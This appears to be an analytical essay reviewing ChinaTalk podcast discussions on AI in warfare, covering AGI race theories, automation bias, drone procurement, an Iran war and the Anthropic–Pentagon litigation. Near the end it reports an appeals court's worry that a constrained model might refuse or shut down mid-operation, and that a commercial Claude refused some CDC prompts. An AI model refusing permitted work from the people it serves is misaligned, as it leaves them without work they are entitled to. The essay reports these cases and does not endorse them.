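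Weapons that don't communicate with each other may attack the same target, a problem the conversation didn't cover. If fifty weapons each picked at random among fifty targets, on average about eighteen targets would get no weapon, while others would get two or three. Planners can reduce this waste by giving each weapon its own area before launch, but this works badly if the targets move.

### Would China attack to stop American AGI?

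Schneider also raised what he called an "odd" theory of how a war might begin: one side comes close to AGI, and the other attacks to stop it. For China to attack the United States on these grounds, Horowitz said, its leaders would have to believe three things:

- AGI is a finish line, and a country's capabilities jump when it crosses.
- Second place is worthless, because the winner's new capabilities cancel everything its rivals have.
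- Progress is visible enough for an attacker to know what to hit and when.

Horowitz doubted all of them. He thought China's leaders would attack only if they were almost certain that they couldn't catch up, and probably also that AGI would cancel their nuclear deterrent. If they had even a little doubt, waiting would be safer than attacking a nuclear power in peacetime, which he called close to unprecedented. Countries have attacked a rival's technology before, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

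Schneider said he was "sold by arguments one and three," probably meaning that AGI isn't a single threshold and that second place is worth having. The third premise was the visibility of progress, but Horowitz gave his objections in a different order, ending with the chance of catching up. Schneider then immediately cited DeepSeek as proof that a rival could follow within about three months.

He then suggested that China might use sabotage, hacking and assassination rather than missiles, on the model of Israel's long campaign against Iran's nuclear program. Horowitz agreed that China could become more unpleasant, but not that such attacks would be decisive. He said that AI companies were already under constant cyberattack, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, had been very hard to carry out. Disabling one American data center would leave many others running,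 and an attacker caught harming researchers might start the war anyway. He also complained that such arguments are hard to falsify, since their supporters can always imagine another plot.

Progress since 2025 has given little support to the idea that the AI race has a finish line. The evidence is mixed on whether the country in second place can keep up. Distillation, or training one model on another's output, helps followers do so. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can copy the logic of the public models the Pentagon relies on without breaking into its systems. The following month, Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in this way. Computing power is harder to copy, and in ChinaTalk's *Jordan Talks AI with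 Sebastian Mallaby*, Schneider argued that it gives the United States a more durable edge than the quality of its models.

Distillation also requires access to the model. If an American lab kept its best model to itself, rivals could not train on its answers, and its lead might last longer. But they would also know less about what the model could do and where it ran, so a first strike would be harder to aim. The theory requires both that second place looks bad and that rivals can see the leader's progress, but the secrecy that makes second place look worse also hides that progress.

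If AI made submarines easy to find, a country could lose the part of its nuclear force most likely to survive an attack. This is the most alarming way that second place in AI could become worthless. In March 2026 Schneider discussed undersea detection with Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire as one way that AI could change deterrence. Such detection remains a possibility, and it would develop slowly because a navy would have to build and place the sensors.

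### A lead that matters briefly

Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, takes a position between Horowitz's and Amodei's. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he says AI progress is "spiky," fast in some skills and slow in others, and that AGI will not arrive like the Messiah and sweep everything away. He worries that the Pentagon uses the prospect of AGI as an excuse to wait. He encountered similar reasoning as under secretary of the Navy in the 1990s, when some officers wanted to put off vaccinating troops against anthrax until a single vaccine could stop every biological weapon.

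But Danzig does think being first matters in cyber operations, where AI can help both attackers and defenders find software flaws. A country that gets a new capability early can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them, or hide backdoors in an opponent's systems as a deterrent. He calls this advantage "significant but perishable." He expects rivals to catch up fast, but he thinks a short lead can be critical for a country that knows how to use it, and that self-improving AI might let the leader pull further ahead.

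This is a better argument for hurrying than the Manhattan Project analogy, because it does not depend on anyone winning a race. Events have also supported it. In November 2025, four months after Danzig spoke, Anthropic reported that a state actor had used AI to orchestrate an espionage campaign, as a reader noted in a comment below the transcript. The following spring came Claude Mythos, which found software flaws that were decades old.

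Danzig's co-interviewer, Teddy Collins, had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House and had more often seen the opposite mistake. Officials told him they fully understood the importance of AI, then said it might speed up some well-defined process by 30 percent within 18 months. Danzig thought this was part of the same problem, and compared the officials to the law firm where he had once worked, which welcomed the personal computer as a good machine for word processing.

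### The "I believe" button

ChinaTalk introduced its March 2026 episode on autonomous weapons by saying the real risk was more about "generals over-trusting their dashboards" than killer drones. The panel on the Iran war spent much of its time on the same problem.

Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins, told ChinaTalk that AI in its current form is a bureaucratic technology, and that no bureaucracy is bigger than the Pentagon. It summarizes reports and translates between the vocabularies of different military branches. Emmy Probasco agreed and gave an example. Before American officers share intelligence with an ally, someone has to remove what the ally isn't allowed to see. The ally might be allowed to know that aircraft are present, but not how many. A language model can check the text against the rules and draft a safe version for a person to review.

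However, the paperwork in a military headquarters includes plans for strikes. Bryan Clark said that players in his wargames eventually accept whatever the AI recommends, because the situation becomes too complex and time runs out. He calls this pressing the "I believe" button. It is an example of automation bias, which means trusting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Clark argued that safeguards on an autonomous weapon achieve little if nobody has checked the plan for using it.

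In a study with Lauren Kahn, Probasco compared how far American crews were taught to trust two similar air defense systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. The Army gave Patriot to more junior crews with less training, and in its early manuals told them, in effect, to turn the system on and leave it alone because it was smarter than they were. The Navy told Aegis crews that any mistake would be entirely their fault. Patriot crews who left the system alone have killed people by shooting down friendly aircraft. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Probasco said that the system had been right and the crew had not trusted it. Officers therefore need to know when a machine is likely to be right, as well as when to be suspicious of it.

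Horowitz was more optimistic. In a draft paper with Kahn and Laura Resnick Samotin, he found West Point cadets substantially less prone to automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education. He credits military training in general, not just AI training. West Point's selective admissions could also explain some of the gap, and a study of cadets' individual judgment may not predict how generals or a tired staff would act weeks into a war. Clark's wargames come closer to those conditions, though he gave no figures. Horowitz welcomed the games because the military can learn what to fix from the confusion in them.

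Danzig thinks people exaggerate how much humans decide even now. A president facing a nuclear attack might have 30 minutes to respond, and would rely on satellites and computer models that he probably doesn't understand.

### Claude is not a missile seeker

Horowitz distinguishes language models from the software inside weapons. He said the last thing anyone should do is put Claude, "trained on the slop of the internet," in a weapon. Anthropic was right about that in its dispute with the Pentagon. A military would instead use a purpose-built algorithm, probably not a language model, trained on data chosen for the task.

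Target-recognition software and language models fail differently. An engineer can show a tank-recognition program thousands of images, count its mistakes and forbid its use where it does badly. A language model accepts almost any question, so no test can cover everything an officer might ask, and its wrong answers may be persuasively written. Banning language models in weapons would not affect most autonomous weapons, and strict rules for autonomous weapons would not stop a chatbot from drafting a bad plan.

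This distinction may become less clear. Collins noted that one general model can now do many jobs for which the government used to build separate systems. The PLA has already asked for a DeepSeek-based system to command unmanned vehicles. In an episode with Ike Harris, a former naval officer and congressional aide, Schneider listed open-weight models "at the edge," meaning on or near the weapons, among China's advantages.

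### The data nobody wants to label

Software built for a particular task needs data prepared for that task. In *Data is the Hard Part*, published by ChinaTalk on October 6, 2026, Schneider and Phoebe Chow complain that everyone wants AI that wins wars, but very few people want to collect, label, store and test the data behind it.

Pentagon officials have been saying this for years. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's AI Problem Is Dirty Data* (2019), Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI center, said he couldn't think of any military data that was "really truly AI-ready." In January 2023 the Pentagon's AI chief, Craig Martell, warned that machine learning would create jobs for the military to fill rather than reduce them, because people have to label the data. "If we don't label at scale, we're not going to win," he said in C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's AI chief says data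 labeling is key to win race* (2023). Wang, whose company sold labeled data, told Congress that data was the ammunition of AI warfare.

More data doesn't automatically help. CSET's *Messier than Oil* questions whether China's huge stores of raw data give it a meaningful military advantage, much as Greg Allen did. Language models have eased the shortage of training data for office work, since they learn from ordinary text that nobody has to label. But recordings of a new submarine or infrared images of a new missile are still scarce, because the owner tries to keep them secret. Ukraine collects fresh images of Russian vehicles every day because it is at war with Russia. The United States and China have no comparable record of fighting each other.

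The same gap makes testing hard. Harris's episode opens with the question of how to evaluate a model for a war that a country can fight only once. Nobody can repeat a decision to invade thousands of times, as a programmer can repeat a coding test. ChinaTalk is now trying to start a field of research on such evaluations, because it assumes that senior leaders in Washington and elsewhere already use AI for strategic decisions.

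## What do ChinaTalk and its guests say about the US response?

Better data and tests will not help a military that takes years to buy new technology. Horowitz fears that the Pentagon will adopt AI too slowly, partly because of his own time there, when he helped start Replicator, a program for cheap autonomous systems. The Biden administration announced it in 2023 with a war against China in mind.

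### Forty briefings

To pay for Replicator's first round, the Pentagon had to shift about 0.05 percent of the defense budget from other purposes, or about $425 million out of $850 billion. Horowitz told ChinaTalk in 2025 that this took more than 40 briefings to Congress, many of them by the deputy secretary of defense. He blamed a budget process that dates from Robert McNamara's time as defense secretary in the Vietnam era, and a Congress that often fails to pass a budget, which stops the Pentagon from starting new programs. He said that fourteen people can block a new weapon but no one person can approve it. He conceded that every rule the appropriations committees impose is a response to something the Pentagon once did.

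Bill LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under Biden, had less patience with the new technology. He advised people who heard a "liquored-up story" about it to ask when production would start, how many units there would be and what each would cost. Horowitz retorted that LaPlante thought it was still 1995. But these are good questions about Replicator, and Horowitz doesn't answer them in his account. The "multiple thousands" of systems he mentioned are what the money was meant to buy, not the number that reached the troops. The briefings are good evidence that Congress moves slowly, but not that the program worked.

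Horowitz expected the Trump administration to continue in the same direction, "whether they call it Replicator or not," and he liked what Hegseth had told the Senate about innovation. Joshi was less hopeful, because he doubted that people who had disrupted the car and rocket industries would know how to deal with a congressman whose only concern is getting the factory built in his own state.

### Why the United States can't copy Ukraine

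Schneider asked why, if Ukraine can build a million and a half drones a year, a determined United States couldn't do the same. Joshi's answer began with the war. Ukraine has suspended many peacetime rules, and an American company could not easily put an explosives plant next to a town. Western governments also demand more of a drone, including protection against hacking and heavy jamming, while Ukraine accepts whatever is good enough. And Ukraine has turned its large pool of software engineers over to the war effort. (Joshi said that it had "nationalized" the IT sector, which is putting it strongly.)

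Joshi said Ukraine's drone supply chain was still full of Chinese components, though some companies were finding alternatives. American law bars the Pentagon from building its drones that way. Even without the law, depending on Chinese parts would be a poor way to prepare for a war with China, which could stop selling them.

Horowitz agreed with all this but was more optimistic about cost, because a drone that the United States can afford to lose may be far too expensive for Ukraine. He also wanted the Pentagon to be able to replace a weapon's software without replacing the weapon. If only the manufacturer can supply the software, the price tends to rise and the Pentagon may miss out on a better alternative.

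### Cheap drones and expensive interceptors over Iran

A year later, in the war with Iran, US forces used LUCAS, an attack drone that Horowitz called the first American precise mass system. He said it cost less than $100,000, could fly a couple of thousand kilometers and was a copy of Iran's Shahed-136, which drew partly on West German technology from the 1980s. In 2025 he had put the price of an advanced cruise missile at $3 million, enough to buy at least 30 LUCAS drones.

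ChinaTalk calls the war "America's First Precise Mass Campaign" in its show notes. Horowitz declined to use that label when Schneider suggested it, because American forces were also firing older weapons such as Tomahawk missiles. He was right to be careful, since nobody on the panel said how many LUCAS drones the United States had launched or what they had hit.

On defense, by contrast, Horowitz complained about answering a $50,000 shot with a million-dollar interceptor, a ratio of 20 to 1. He later mentioned interceptors at $2 million, which would make it 40 to 1. These were round numbers given in conversation, and they overstate the problem in one respect, because crews had already turned to guns and jammers against the Shaheds. They also leave out the value of what the interceptor protects, which is far more than $2 million if the target is a warship.

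The more serious problem is running out of interceptors. Clark said that ballistic missiles were still using them up at a high rate, and that Gulf states now had to protect shopping malls and airports from drones as well. Horowitz said on the fourth day of the war that if this continued, the Pentagon would "in theory" have to bring stocks from the Pacific. Probasco added that the Navy had already sent ships to the Middle East that could have been doing other things.

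### What the guests knew about Claude

The guests knew less about Claude's part in the war. Probasco told ChinaTalk that all the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations, have the Maven Smart System, and that Claude is integrated into it. Central Command, which was running the war, had the most experience with Maven, so she presumed it was using Claude too. But she said she didn't know exactly what it was doing and was happy not to know.

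Even if she was right, that would not mean Claude chose targets. Maven does many things that involve no AI, such as moving data. Clark thought its menus were so clumsy that an AI helper was almost essential at wartime speed. Probasco thought AI was more useful for handling the volume of data and for dull jobs such as writing the daily report.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes an April 8 court order in which three judges wrote that the Pentagon had used Claude "in connection with various military operations" since 2024. The order is much better evidence than a panelist's presumption, but it doesn't name the operations. The hosts of Second Breakfast were also guessing about Claude's reported role in the American raid on Venezuela, and Stark said Claude might have been making maps.

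Clark also inferred that Anthropic's people must be involved in the military's daily use of Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives this inference little support. Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has no back door into Claude once the Pentagon has installed it in a national security system. The company also can't see directly how the Pentagon uses the model, and it has no technical means of enforcing its usage rules, which are promises in a contract.

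### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Those rules caused the dispute. In the fall of 2025, according to Lin's order, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both were already in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

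Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," called Anthropic's concerns understandable and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop them. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and everyone who works with the Pentagon. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from an Anthropic executive, but the government didn't dispute it.

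Eight hours before the deadline, Schneider, Robinson and colleagues noted in *Anthropic v DoW* that the two threats contradicted each other. McIntosh pointed out that one implied the military must have Claude, while the other implied nobody could safely use it. Lin relied on the same contradiction six months later. At 3:47 that afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then issued the designation and banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company.

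### Who decides what a model is for?

On March 3, Schneider asked his panel for the strongest part of the government's case. Horowitz said that the Pentagon thinks of AI as it thinks of a Lockheed missile, and that Lockheed doesn't get to say which countries the military may fire it at. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the think tank America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) made the related argument that a supplier creates uncertainty for military operations when it keeps control over lawful uses of a product those operations depend on.

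In Anthropic's reply on February 26, Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but he called current frontier models "simply not reliable enough" to run them. Schneider compared Anthropic to a manufacturer whose machine is rated for 200 miles an hour and whose customer insists on 400. Robinson said that in Pentagon terms the statement meant "TRL 5," the middle of a nine-step scale of technological readiness. McIntosh found it refreshing for a defense contractor to admit that its product wasn't ready.

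The missile comparison holds for choosing targets, since nobody wants Lockheed to do that, but it is weaker for reliability, because a missile maker also tells the buyer what its product can't do. Anthropic wanted to do more than warn the Pentagon, though. It wanted a contract that would forbid the use even if the Pentagon's own testers later disagreed with the company.

Concern about reliability is also a weak argument for the other restriction, on surveillance. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but his larger objection was that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't anticipate, and a more reliable model would make that problem worse.

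Horowitz and Clark both thought that nobody in the government had proposed a use that Anthropic opposed. Horowitz attributed the fight to personalities, politics and a loss of trust. This is plausible, but the question of control still matters because the two sides were negotiating over what the Pentagon could do later without asking Anthropic.

### Directive 3000.09

Stark thought the Pentagon had already answered fears about "kill bots" in Directive 3000.09, which he said states "pretty explicitly" what the military can and can't do with autonomous weapons. Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive in 2023, was less sure that outsiders could learn this from the text, which he said was written for insiders and could easily mislead. He wanted either a new policy or a proper public explanation of the old one.

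The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that senior officials review many new designs. Some campaigners accused Horowitz's office of opening a path to such weapons, while other critics said it was overregulating them. He took this as a sign that the balance was about right, though criticism from both sides is weak evidence of that.

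Horowitz's better argument is that the directive mostly explains how to comply with rules that apply to every weapon, "whether it's a bow and arrow" or an AI tool. Without it, the same testing and laws of war should still keep a bad weapon out of service. That depends on the testers and lawyers doing their jobs. Robinson said on the February episode that the Pentagon's general counsel had stopped looking critically at what the department did and had become a personal law firm for Hegseth. If Robinson is right, the directive matters more than Horowitz suggests, but the department is also less likely to follow it.

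### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. Lin struck down one designation on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had relied on a four-page memorandum written mostly after the fact. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and worried that an overly constrained model might shut down during an important operation.

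| Government action | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Designation under federal procurement law | Stands; the appeals court upheld it 2–1 |
| Designation under a separate military law | Lin struck it down |
| Trump's ban across the government | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Lin blocked it |

The majority's worry is reasonable, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though the military uses a different version. But the government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the worry applies equally to OpenAI and xAI, which have their own agreements for classified work.

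On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on November 20.

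ChinaTalk has supported Anthropic in this litigation and has received a grant from the company. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists ChinaTalk among the groups and individuals that filed a brief supporting Anthropic on March 12, nine days after the emergency episode, and another in April. This doesn't refute what ChinaTalk's guests said, and several of them gave the Pentagon's side a fair hearing.

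### Is this military-civil fusion?

Stark had seen several people call Hegseth's ultimatum an American version of military-civil fusion, and he thought they had a point. He said that under the Chinese policy, companies build great things and the state then says, in effect, "gimme," which kills innovation in the long run.

The comparison makes both countries look bad, but it isn't very accurate about China. The PLA contract records from 2023 and 2024 show hundreds of companies, many of them private, competing for fairly small contracts. The records can't rule out pressure behind the scenes, but they look more like ordinary procurement than confiscation. It also isn't obvious that the policy has killed innovation, since Chinese companies built DeepSeek and Qwen while it was in force.

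On March 3, Schneider discussed a closer parallel, Xi's treatment of Jack Ma. Ma had become too prominent and too independent for Xi's liking, and the state wrecked the plans of his finance company, Ant. The US government also seemed to be punishing a company, Anthropic, for talking back. But Schneider said American officials lack Xi's powers. If they went ahead with the designation, he said, "Anthropic's going to sue and they're going to win."

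He was half right. Anthropic sued, which Ma could not do, and a judge blocked the most sweeping measures, including one that would have barred every defense contractor from dealing with the company. But Anthropic lost in the other court and says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The appeals judges who refused to suspend the designation in April called the danger to the company "relatively contained" and were reluctant to manage military suppliers during a war. American courts limit this kind of pressure, but they are slow and defer to the Pentagon most when it says lives are at stake. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes other companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, which is close to what Stark feared.

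### Did China win?

"The winner in the Anthropic versus Pentagon feud is China," Horowitz said on March 3. He reasoned that if the dispute deprived American national security agencies of one of the best AI companies, the United States would lose and its main rival would gain.

The Pentagon has canceled its contracts with Anthropic and begun removing Claude from its systems, so part of the condition holds. Changing suppliers doesn't improve the PLA's own models. How much it helps China depends on how good the replacements are and how long it takes to rebuild Maven's workflows around them. None of the guests tried to estimate either.

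Henry Farrell expected the damage to come more slowly. He knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used its tools for coercing foreign companies against an American one, and he thought Silicon Valley's lawyers would notice. Probasco expected startups that exist to sell weapons to keep working with the Pentagon, but worried about losing companies with good commercial prospects that could do without it. Schneider thought Anthropic was one of these, since government contracts contributed almost nothing to its growth. The evidence so far is mixed. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, while OpenAI itself took classified work.

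China could also benefit through trade policy. Horowitz noted that Anthropic had been the most outspoken AI company in opposing sales of advanced chips to China, which had already annoyed the White House. If Anthropic loses its influence there because of the feud, China may gain more from that than from any change to Maven.

But the break between Anthropic and the government is not complete. Just after the designation, the Pentagon was still negotiating with the company and told it the two sides were "very close." In August, Lin noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas.
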